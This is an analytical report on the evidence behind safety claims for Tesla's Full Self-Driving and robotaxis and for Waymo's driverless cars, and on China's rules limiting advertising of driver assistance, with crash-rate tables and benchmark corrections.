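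Tesla has a better point about crashes that aren't reported to the police. Its cars log their own collisions, while the federal figures miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes. If the same share of airbag crashes went unreported, Benedetti's factor of three would rise to 4.4. The adjustment should probably be smaller, since people are more likely to call the police after a crash that sets off an airbag.

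Tesla's claims about minor collisions and off-highway driving aren't independent evidence, because any error in its tow-away benchmark, the US average for major collisions, carries over into them. No federal figure matches Tesla's definition of a minor collision, so Tesla estimates one by multiplying the benchmark by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. It splits the US average between highways and other roads in a similar way.

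### Newer cars and easier roads

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, and the average US vehicle is 12.8. Ten safety researchers told Reuters that this age gap skews the result, because most carmakers have added features such as automatic emergency braking since the older vehicles were built.

Tesla's own fleet gives a rough idea of how much the car itself affects collision rates, apart from FSD. Drive Tesla Canada reports that Teslas without active safety features, mostly early models, travelled 855,000 miles per major collision. Newer Teslas driven manually travelled 2.2 million, 2.6 times as far. Teslas using FSD travelled 2.4 times as far as the newer ones driven manually. Some of the 2.6-fold difference may arise because owners of old and new Teslas drive differently.

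FSD also does more of its driving on highways. Tesla's evidence page for European regulators gives North American collisions and miles for four types of road from January to October 2025, so it is possible to correct for this. Multiplying FSD's miles on each type of road by the crash rate of manually driven Teslas on that type shows how many major collisions their drivers would have had on the same mix of roads.

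| Type of road | FSD miles | Expected at the manual rate | Actual with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 million | 257 | 142 |
| Arterial | 201 million | 92 | 29 |
| Urban collector | 423 million | 321 | 162 |
| Local access | 82 million | 82 | 49 |
| Total | 1,912 million | 752 | 382 |

Dividing 752 by 382 gives 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8 to 2.2. Without the correction, the same data give 2.5.

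| FSD compared with | How many times safer |
|---|---|
| US average, tow-away crashes | 8.0 |
| Older Teslas without active safety features | 6.2 |
| Newer Teslas driven manually | 2.4 |
| Newer Teslas driven manually, same mix of roads (2025) | 2.0 |

Tesla and its critics largely agree on the arithmetic of this last comparison. Koopman used the November 2025 report to compare highway driving with FSD on and off and got a ratio of 1.8, matching the highway row above. In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy, said that FSD goes twice as far between collisions as manual driving, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, a post on a vendor's blog. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most valid one, but its advertising uses the much larger number.

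### Crashes that Tesla doesn't count

Tesla counts a crash as involving its driver-assistance system if the system was on within five seconds before impact, while the federal order uses 30 seconds. Five seconds can be too short, because a driver may see a hazard and switch the system off earlier than that. NHTSA analysed 109 Autopilot crashes from before a 2023 recall and found that an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds ahead in 59 of them, and more than ten seconds ahead in 19. But the analysis doesn't show how many drivers switched the system off that early.

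If a longer window added 10% to FSD's 382 collisions, the ratio showing its advantage would fall from 2.0 to 1.8. Removing the advantage would take another 370 collisions, which would nearly double Tesla's count.

Tesla's count also misses some crashes because the company relies on the car to report them. Tesla acknowledges that a poor mobile connection or damage to the car's communication system can affect its data, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it never received data. Tesla replies, in a passage SamJoe quotes on an owners' forum, that makers of less connected cars often don't learn about a crash until a customer tells them.

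The US average comes from police reports, which don't depend on the car's modem. Tesla's data can miss crashes that destroy the modem, which makes FSD look safer when Tesla compares it with the US average. The missing crashes are likely to be among the worst. They matter less in the comparison with manually driven Teslas, which can lose data in the same way, unless crashes with FSD on are more likely to destroy the modem.

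Tesla's safety report gives no figure for deaths. The company argues that a car's sensors can't detect whether anyone died, and Koopman answers that Tesla has to report deaths to NHTSA anyway. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the federal data for July 2026, four of them fatal.

At its pace in late April, the FSD fleet would drive about 900 million miles in a month. At the national rate, about ten people would die over that distance. Comparing that number with the four crashes in a month doesn't show that FSD is safer, because the four may include some with Autopilot, most FSD miles are on highways, some are outside the US, and a driver was supervising.

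Tesla says that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, which would be nearly 90% of US road deaths in 2025. The estimate assumes that Teslas with FSD replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each Tesla is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. Some of the researchers Reuters consulted called the estimate meaningless.

### Drivers choose when to switch it on

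Correcting for the type of road doesn't make the miles equally difficult. Drivers can turn FSD off in rain, in complicated traffic or when they don't like what it is doing. Research cited by Reuters shows that people often avoid driver assistance in such situations. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly shuts itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for human drivers too.

Drivers' choice of when to use FSD could have a large effect on the comparison. Suppose that 20% of manually driven miles on city streets are hard, with five times the crash rate of easy ones, and that FSD is exactly as safe as a person. If drivers use FSD only for easy miles, manual driving will have 1.8 times FSD's crash rate. If 10% of FSD miles are hard, the ratio is about 1.3. These numbers are invented, but they show that selection could account for some or even most of a two-fold advantage.

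Tesla concedes this problem in its European filing and offers tests on fixed routes as a partial answer. In six European cities, FSD went through more than 230,000 predefined encounters with features such as crosswalks and traffic lights. It passed over 99% of them and had no events that Tesla classed as safety-critical. The routes stay the same whatever the weather, so drivers can't avoid the difficult parts. But a pass rate doesn't show whether a human would have done better.

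The filing also reports 793,000 test miles in Europe without a collision due to FSD. This is weak evidence, because manually driven Teslas there would be expected to have only 0.2 major collisions over that distance. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a newer European result, in which Tesla found 4.1 times fewer crashes over 63 million miles than in its manually driven cars. If that figure refers to major collisions, it would rest on only four or five of them, since manual drivers would have had about 18.

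Changes in where people use FSD also make the trend over time harder to interpret. Motorhead argues that FSD is getting worse, saying that crashes have grown faster than miles driven. In the federal data for January to September 2026, airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance rose by 186% from a year earlier off the highway, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. But the share of FSD miles driven off the highway also rose, from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in the latest one. At FSD's 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise its overall crash rate by about 7%.

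### The driver's share of the result

Even a perfect comparison of FSD on and off would measure a person with FSD against a person without it. To see why this matters for driverless cars, suppose that every major collision with FSD on begins with a mistake by the software. If FSD makes such a mistake once every m miles, and drivers catch a share c of them, then

miles per collision = m ÷ (1 − c)

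The result is 5.3 million miles between crashes whether FSD makes a dangerous mistake every 530,000 miles and drivers catch 90% of them, or makes one every 53,000 miles and drivers catch 99%. Without a driver, both versions would crash far more often than a person driving a newer Tesla, who goes 2.2 million miles between crashes. The software alone would match that person only if drivers were catching no more than about 58% of its mistakes. This calculation makes FSD look worse than it is, because other road users cause some of its collisions, but we still can't work out c, the share of mistakes that drivers catch, from the crash record.

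The best available evidence on takeovers is anecdotal. Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers, who annotate video for training. Two described clips in which drivers took over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters didn't see the videos, and labelers see many failures because reviewing them is part of the job. One former employee said that the number of miles between interventions, shown on screens in the office, "would go up and down like the stock market". Tesla, by contrast, says in its European filing that disengagement rates have been falling. Tesla has the data to resolve this, and could publish the number of interventions for each software version and how many prevented a crash.

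Tesla's figures are still useful for comparing newer Teslas with FSD on and off. On the same types of road, their owners have about half as many major collisions per mile with FSD on, and 382 collisions are too many for that difference to be luck. Koopman thinks a fair comparison could still find FSD more dangerous. That is possible, but the effects of selection and missing crashes would both have to be large, together accounting for more than a factor of two.

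### The robotaxis

Tesla's driverless taxis have no owner at the wheel whose attention could affect their safety figures, so the taxis need a separate calculation. Their record also doesn't apply to FSD in general. Motorhead says the taxis run a modified version of the software, and former employees told Reuters that Tesla filmed and annotated the Austin service area extensively before the launch there.

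An early article, *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026), calculated that the robotaxis crash four times as often as human drivers. It divided an estimated 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes reported by January 2026, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles, and compared this with Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers. Against a figure of one crash every 500,000 miles, attributed to NHTSA, the robotaxis crash eight times as often.

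This comparison repeats Tesla's tow-truck mistake, but to Tesla's disadvantage. Tesla counts a minor collision only if the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Two of the 14 crashes involved a robotaxi backing into something at 1 or 2 mph, which is probably too slow to qualify, but the federal order requires a report anyway. The figure of 500,000 miles also seems to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles, which would overstate the distance human drivers travel between crashes by a factor of about 1.7.

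Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. On its July earnings call, the company said the cars had driven over 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The word "notable" matters because the federal data list about three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes through September, in nearly 2 million driverless miles, plus 19 earlier crashes with monitors aboard.

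If the mileage was 2 million, the 24 crashes amount to 12 per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.7 to 17.9 under the Poisson model. Whether that rate is good depends on the benchmark.

| Human benchmark | Expected in 2 million miles | Robotaxi crashes that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crash per 500,000 miles | 4 | 24 | 6 times worse |
| Police-reported, 3.3 per million miles | 6.6 | 24 | 3.6 times worse |
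| Tesla's minor collisions, one per 229,000 miles | 8.7 | 24 | 2.7 times worse |
| Police-reported, counting only the more serious robotaxi crashes | 6.6 | 5 or 6 | About the same |
| Any reported injury, 3.77 per million miles | 7.5 | 1 | 7 times better |

The fourth row uses Jang's estimate, 19% to 26%, to leave out crashes too minor for a police report. It is the fairest of the crash comparisons, but it includes only five or six crashes, so the robotaxis could be anywhere from several times better to almost twice as bad as human drivers.

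The injury row appears to favor Tesla. Motorhead mentions only one injury among the driverless crashes, in September, the same month in which The Machine Record lists the Dallas pothole case. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have less than a 1% chance of so few injury crashes in 2 million miles. But the benchmark for human drivers comes from the city streets where Waymo operates, and Motorhead doesn't give a source for the mileage. If the fleet had driven only 1 million miles, the chance would be 11%, too high for the result to be convincing.

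The mileage also affects the trend. Motorhead emphasises that driverless crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. But if both mileage figures are right, the cars had about nine crashes in their first 380,000 miles or so and 15 in the next 1.6 million, which means the crash rate fell by more than half while the monthly count rose.

Motorhead found that a remote operator was driving in five of the crashes, three of them since Tesla began removing the monitors. In at least four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its rival Zoox describes remote driving at the time of a crash. Excluding these crashes because the software wasn't driving would make the software look better but hide the situations it couldn't handle.

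Crash counts for Tesla's newest car, the Cybercab, need the same care. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the car's first two months in service. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four of the eight crashes happened on driverless taxi duty, all at about 5 mph or less. The two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver.

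Tesla could improve on all of these comparisons by publishing its driverless mileage and the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed, since the cars have now driven about far enough for a count of zero to be useful evidence about their safety.

### The senators' letter

On June 16, 2026, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies disclose this kind of information. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they object to Tesla's tow-away benchmark, the age of the cars it compares, the five-second window and the lost telemetry. They rely on Reuters for the first three objections and largely on Koopman for the last, so the letter adds political pressure but little new evidence.

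The senators wanted companies to report miles driven, fleet size, road types and the methods behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports on incidents that didn't involve a crash, such as a car passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance. They gave NHTSA until July 6 to say whether it had ever evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer, whether it had requested the underlying data, and why it lets Tesla redact its crash reports.

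NHTSA's only known public answer is that it received the letter and is reviewing it (Kirkham, 2026, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*). When Reuters asked the agency about Tesla's safety claims a few weeks earlier, it referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment on Tesla's statistics.

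## How strong is the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people?

Waymo describes its robotaxis as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). The evidence for this number is much better than the evidence for Tesla's similar-sounding one. Nobody sits at the wheel to prevent crashes, Waymo publishes its mileage, and outside researchers have reached similar conclusions. Still, the size of the advantage depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's own data support a tenfold advantage for serious-injury crashes and some other kinds, such as those that injure pedestrians, but only a five- to sixfold advantage for all crashes with an injury. An outside study supports about a threefold advantage for police-reportable crashes.

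### From 183 crashes to 82%

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo counts the crashes on those miles using the reports it files with the federal government, regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was properly parked, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.

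The human crash rates come from state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It compares crashes that caused an injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment, because companies must report far milder collisions than people do. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Since June 2025, Waymo's public page has focused on the most severe outcomes (Waymo release notes, 2025), though the milder ones remain in the downloads.

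Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo drives 70% of its miles downtown, human drivers covering the same ground would average 4.8, so that is the fair benchmark. (These numbers are invented.)

The last step applies only to the any-injury outcome. Because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it from about 2.57 to 3.77 per million miles. Multiplying each city's rate by Waymo's mileage there gives the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers. The table shows this calculation, using the rates and mileage on Waymo's data page.

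| City | Waymo miles | Human rate per million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 1.95 | 180 | 52 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 6.71 | 553 | 55 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 2.49 | 167 | 58 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.25 | 68 | 11 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 6.44 | 56 | 7 | 87% |
| Total | 271.3 million | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

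The overall reduction is 82% (1 − 183 ÷ 1,024), with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 85%. The interval accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in the benchmark. The San Francisco benchmark matters most because it supplies 54% of the expected crashes from 30% of the miles. Without San Francisco, the reduction is 73%. With all five cities but without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, it would be 74%.

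The page gives a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, or three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. Cases stay "unknown" until Waymo gets the report, so the count could rise. If it doubled to six, the reduction would still be 90%.

### Four years of results

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this comparison in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, using 7.14 million miles of driving. All seven authors worked for Waymo. They found that Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers would have had.

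The next major study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and was published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It split crashes into 11 types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Peer reviewers can judge whether a method makes sense, but they don't normally audit a company's crash logs or odometers.

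At 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. At 220 million miles, the reductions were 94% and 82%. In the current release, which Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* covered in September 2026, they are 95% and 82%. Waymo's mileage has grown 38-fold since the 2023 study, while the reduction in injury crashes has changed by two percentage points.

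The airbag data suggest the cars have improved. Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. Subtracting those crashes and miles from the current totals leaves about 46 crashes in the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The mix of cities and roads also changed, so better software may not explain the whole drop. But the drop makes it less likely that pooling all the miles obscures a recent decline in safety.

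### The insurers' institute checks the numbers

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, published its own analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo raises the human crash count to allow for crashes that people don't report. *Rise of the machines* instead includes only the robotaxi crashes that a person probably would have reported.

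The researchers started with the federal crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed from 2021 to 2024, and removed hundreds of duplicates. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, which eliminated about a quarter of the remaining records and left 736 crashes. They read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. An airbag deployment counted automatically, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. They kept 22% of the crashes, including 89 that involved Waymo cars, 64 of which happened with nobody driving.

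Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Human drivers in the same places had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

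The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024 and had so few crashes that one fewer would probably have reversed the result. In Waymo's later data for Austin, its cars had 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 68, which suggests the early figure was due to chance.

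The San Francisco result is harder to explain because Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers have. The two figures measure different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark by neighbourhood. Both could be right if Waymo's cars have many minor crashes in dense traffic but rarely hurt anyone. But the 90% figure covers only injury crashes, so it doesn't show how often Waymo's cars have any reportable crash in San Francisco.

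Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in 50 million miles, and at the human rate they would have had 203. That gap is far too large for luck to explain. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that nobody can compare 50 million miles with the 222 billion that human drivers covered, but almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes, and the gap is large even allowing for that. Jalopnik also objects that Waymo's cars stay off highways. Highways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so avoiding them should make Waymo's crash rate look worse.

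The researchers' judgement calls about which crashes to count are a more serious weakness. Jang used a language model to apply a similar written standard to the federal reports, and classed 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's driverless count rose in the same proportion, the 68% reduction would become 61%. Jang also notes that about 16% of the crashes IIHS considered too minor, roughly 92 across all companies, had some police involvement. Even if all of them were driverless Waymo crashes that belonged in the count, Waymo's crash rate would still be 23% below the human rate.

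### Insurance claims

Liability claims are a check that doesn't depend on police reports. People who believe a Waymo damaged their car or injured them can claim compensation, so claims also reflect who was responsible, which Waymo's crash counts don't measure.

*Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Jang reports that a follow-up covering 25.3 million miles found nine property claims and two injury claims. These were reductions of 88% and 92%, so human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

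The follow-up also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and the reductions shrank only to 86% and 90%. Newer cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage, although they account for much of the advantage Tesla advertises.

With only two injury claims, though, the true reduction could be as low as about 71%. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before insurers price automated miles differently, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

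That is a reasonable demand for an insurer, but it concerns cost rather than safety. If claims became 88% rarer while the average claim cost twice as much, total claim costs would still fall by 76%. Liability claims cover injuries to other people and damage to their property, so they leave out repairs to Waymo's expensive sensors. Insurers need those repair costs to set a premium, but they have little bearing on whether the cars hurt fewer people.

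### What kinds of crashes remain

Jang's late-2026 crash-type study measures what share of crashes belongs to each type, without using mileage. It draws on 828 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported crashes. Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes under the broader of Jang's two definitions and nearly all under the narrower one.

Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. The share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. For crashes in which one car turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46, but this result is less certain because it depends on how the language model classified each narrative. The difference in turning crashes disappeared when Jang instead counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn and weighted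 the human data to match the driverless cars' driving environment.

The share of a car's crashes that are of one type can't, on its own, show that the car is safe. Single-vehicle crashes could be a small share because the car has few of them or because it has many crashes of other kinds. Waymo's crash rates suggest the first explanation. Its data page lists two single-vehicle injury crashes where human drivers would have had 72, and 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404.

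Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions. It had 88 with injuries, compared with an expected 169, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes. A robotaxi that braked unnecessarily would cause this kind of crash, but the evidence on who hits whom is mostly favourable to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. In Jang's data, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. Unnecessary braking could still cause some of these crashes, but Waymo's braking doesn't seem to cause more rear-end crashes overall.

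### Who supplied the evidence

| Analysis | Miles | Crash records | Human benchmark | Who did the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's data page | Waymo | Waymo's federal reports, plus police reports for serious injuries | State data, adjusted by Waymo | Waymo |
| IIHS study | Waymo | Companies' federal reports | State crash records and federal mileage data | IIHS |
| Insurance studies | Waymo | Liability claims | Insurance claims, adjusted by area | Swiss Re and Waymo |
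| Jang's crash-type study | Not needed | Companies' federal reports | Federal sample of police-reported crashes | Jang |

The IIHS analysis is therefore independent, but most of the data it uses is not. Its close agreement with Waymo on injury crashes shows that Waymo didn't get its result by choosing a convenient method, but not that the underlying mileage and crash reports are right. The insurance studies come closest to using separate crash records, because an injured person starts the claim, but three of the first study's six authors worked for Waymo.

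IIHS also has some connection to Waymo. Waymo's data page has a section headed "Waymo Safety Research Partners" that quotes the institute's chief research officer, David Zuby, praising the company's openness. The San Francisco and Austin results give little reason to suspect that this connection influenced the study.

Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes it as the only major robotaxi operator that does. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Zoox. In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location from every fleet. Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that it supports the stronger reporting requirements IIHS recommends and already meets them voluntarily.

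An error in miles or crashes large enough to erase Waymo's advantage over human drivers on injury crashes would be hard for Waymo to hide. Its injury crash rate would match theirs if it had driven about 49 million miles rather than the 271 million it reported, but more than half of its reported miles were in California, where it also has to give mileage figures to state regulators. If the mileage is right, Waymo would need to have concealed about 840 injury crashes, each with an injured person who might call the police, a lawyer or a reporter. Much smaller errors could matter for serious injuries, where Waymo's total is only three.

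The narratives in the crash reports are easier to slant. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given the companies' narratives of those crashes identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven. Jang based the main rear-end result on the contact points instead. IIHS relied on narratives to judge severity, and Teoh and colleagues call reading them by hand "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

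### Empty cars and average drivers

A human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be hurt, but a robotaxi is often empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Among the more serious driverless crashes in Jang's data, 44% of those with a passenger aboard caused an injury, compared with 14% of those without a passenger.

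Empty cars can account for only part of Waymo's advantage. If they had produced injuries as often as occupied ones, the driverless fleets in Jang's sample would have had about 1.56 times as many injury crashes. Applying that factor to Waymo's 183 injury crashes gives 285, which is still 72% below the benchmark. If the correction for unreported crashes were also removed, the reduction would be 59%. Waymo also points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its crashes with airbag deployment are also down by 82%.

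An objection that is harder to answer is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it is studying whether its cars improve on the driving that happens now. It has tested its software in simulated conflicts against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road, but it can't turn the results into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. As a hypothetical example, if careful, sober drivers had half the average injury-crash rate, Waymo's reduction would be 64% relative to them, compared with 82% relative to the average driver. The right comparison depends on who would otherwise be driving.

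For a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber, professional drivers would be the natural benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted this comparison in San Francisco, but Waymo had only about a million driverless miles at the time. The crash rates it lists for human and automated driving range from about 14 to 64 per million miles. These are many times the human rate in the IIHS study, presumably because companies' records include much milder crashes. Waymo says no public data on ride-hail drivers cover a wide enough range of outcomes for a proper comparison.

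### Deaths, new cities and blocked ambulances

Waymo hasn't yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths. The serious-injury comparison includes deaths, but if a fleet had few crashes and those crashes were unusually deadly, the problem would show up there only if there were enough of them to stand out.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would prevent many of the fatal crashes people cause, but they can't show whether it would cause fatal crashes that no human driver would.

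A good record in five cities also doesn't guarantee the same result in a sixth. Waymo's injury-crash rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its cities, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. If Waymo matched its average rate of 0.67 in a new city where people drive as safely as they do in Phoenix, its rate would be 66% lower than theirs, not 82%.

Jang designed the insurers' weighting method for cities with little crash data of their own. With 648 Waymo crashes in four cities over 116 million miles, each city's own record gets a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, and the shared average supplies the rest. An insurer has no local record for a new city such as Miami, Boston or Denver, so Jang trained a model to find similar places from their road layouts, pedestrian numbers and human crash histories. The estimate for a dense new city would then rely more on data from San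 Francisco than from Phoenix. But the model's advantage over simpler methods would become detectable only with about 12 cities. Waymo now operates in 11, according to Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS*, but Waymo's data page covers five.

Even a good method for matching cities can't make up for data the fleet hasn't collected. None of the five cities gets much snow, so results are harder to predict for Denver and Boston than for Miami. The results also exclude freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human freeway benchmarks for Waymo, but the company says it has driven too few freeway miles to use them yet. California's November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving will slow the accumulation of those miles.

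Crash rates also miss harm that happens without a collision. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Waymo responds to concerns about stopped cars by saying that its figures include any crash in which another vehicle hits one. Those figures still don't count delays in a patient's treatment or the long stoppages during San Francisco's power cut.

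There is no human benchmark here either, because nobody has a comparable count of how often human drivers block ambulances. To cancel out Waymo's safety benefit, the ambulance delays its cars caused would need to have done as much harm as about 55 serious-injury crashes. That seems unlikely on an ordinary day, but a citywide emergency could stop hundreds of its cars when clear roads matter most for ambulances.

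## How has China handled exaggerated claims and disputed tests of driver assistance?

In China, the main disputes have been about words such as "smart driving" and about staged road tests that the public could watch on video, while American companies and their critics argue mostly about crash rates. gov.cn's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars in 2026 have Level 2 driver assistance, and more than 30% have navigation-assisted driving, an advanced form in which the car follows a planned route and can change lanes. The government first restricted what carmakers could say about these systems, then wrote a test they must pass.

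### The Xiaomi crash

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a highway in Anhui province and caught fire. All three people in the car died. Xiaomi, a phone maker that had begun selling electric cars a year earlier, released data from the car. *Stricter Controls Imposed on Marketing of Smart Driving Cars* (Li, 2025) reports that the SU7 was going 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it detected an obstacle and prompted the driver to take over. The driver did so immediately, but the car was still travelling at 97 km/h when it hit the barrier.

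Xiaomi's figures did not show whether the driver had a fair chance to avoid the crash. A schoolteacher whom Li interviewed asked how anyone could solve such a problem in three seconds. The driver may have had less time than that, since Sixth Tone's *China Tells Carmakers* (2025) cites preliminary reports that the system was still on two seconds before the collision. The slowing car would have covered about 60 metres in those two seconds, but hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes about 65 metres to stop a car from 116 km/h. A driver who took control two seconds before impact and instantly braked that hard would therefore still have hit the barrier, though much more slowly.

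Critics also blamed the car's sensors. Xiao (2025), in *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*, reports that Xiaomi had advertised "first-tier intelligent driving technology in China", although the SU7 relied on cameras without lidar. Xiao suggests that the lack of lidar probably limited the car's ability to detect temporary roadblocks. That is plausible, but the car did detect the barrier, so the benefit of lidar would have depended on how much earlier it detected the barrier.

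An official investigation was under way in late April 2025, according to Sixth Tone. Until then, the public argued over figures from Xiaomi and from preliminary reports.

This crash would count against the system under Tesla's five-second window or NHTSA's 30-second one, but not under a rule that required the system to be on at impact.

### The words carmakers may not use

China introduced rules on advertising driver assistance a month before the crash. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the market regulator, SAMR, issued them in a joint notice on February 25, 2025, according to *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The notice's technical annex requires companies to describe their systems truthfully and completely, and forbids names and marketing that suggest a driver could use a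 Level 2 system as an automated one.

On April 16, 2025, MIIT called in nearly 60 carmaker representatives to explain the notice. The ministry's public statement, summarised in Cailian Press' *MIIT* (2025), was general. Details of the specific bans come from a photograph of the meeting's minutes that circulated on social media, which Li describes, and from a transcript that Reuters saw and an attendee confirmed. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) is the source for the limits on software updates.

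| Subject | MIIT's public statement | Leaked minutes or transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | No exaggerated or false claims | No "autonomous", "smart driving", "high-level smart driving", "hands-free", "eyes-free" or "take over" |
| Testing | Test systems fully and define their limits | Run enough tests to verify reliability |
| Software updates | Follow the February notice | No testing or improving systems on customers' cars by remote update without approval |
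| Public trials | Not mentioned | No large-scale public tests for publicity |

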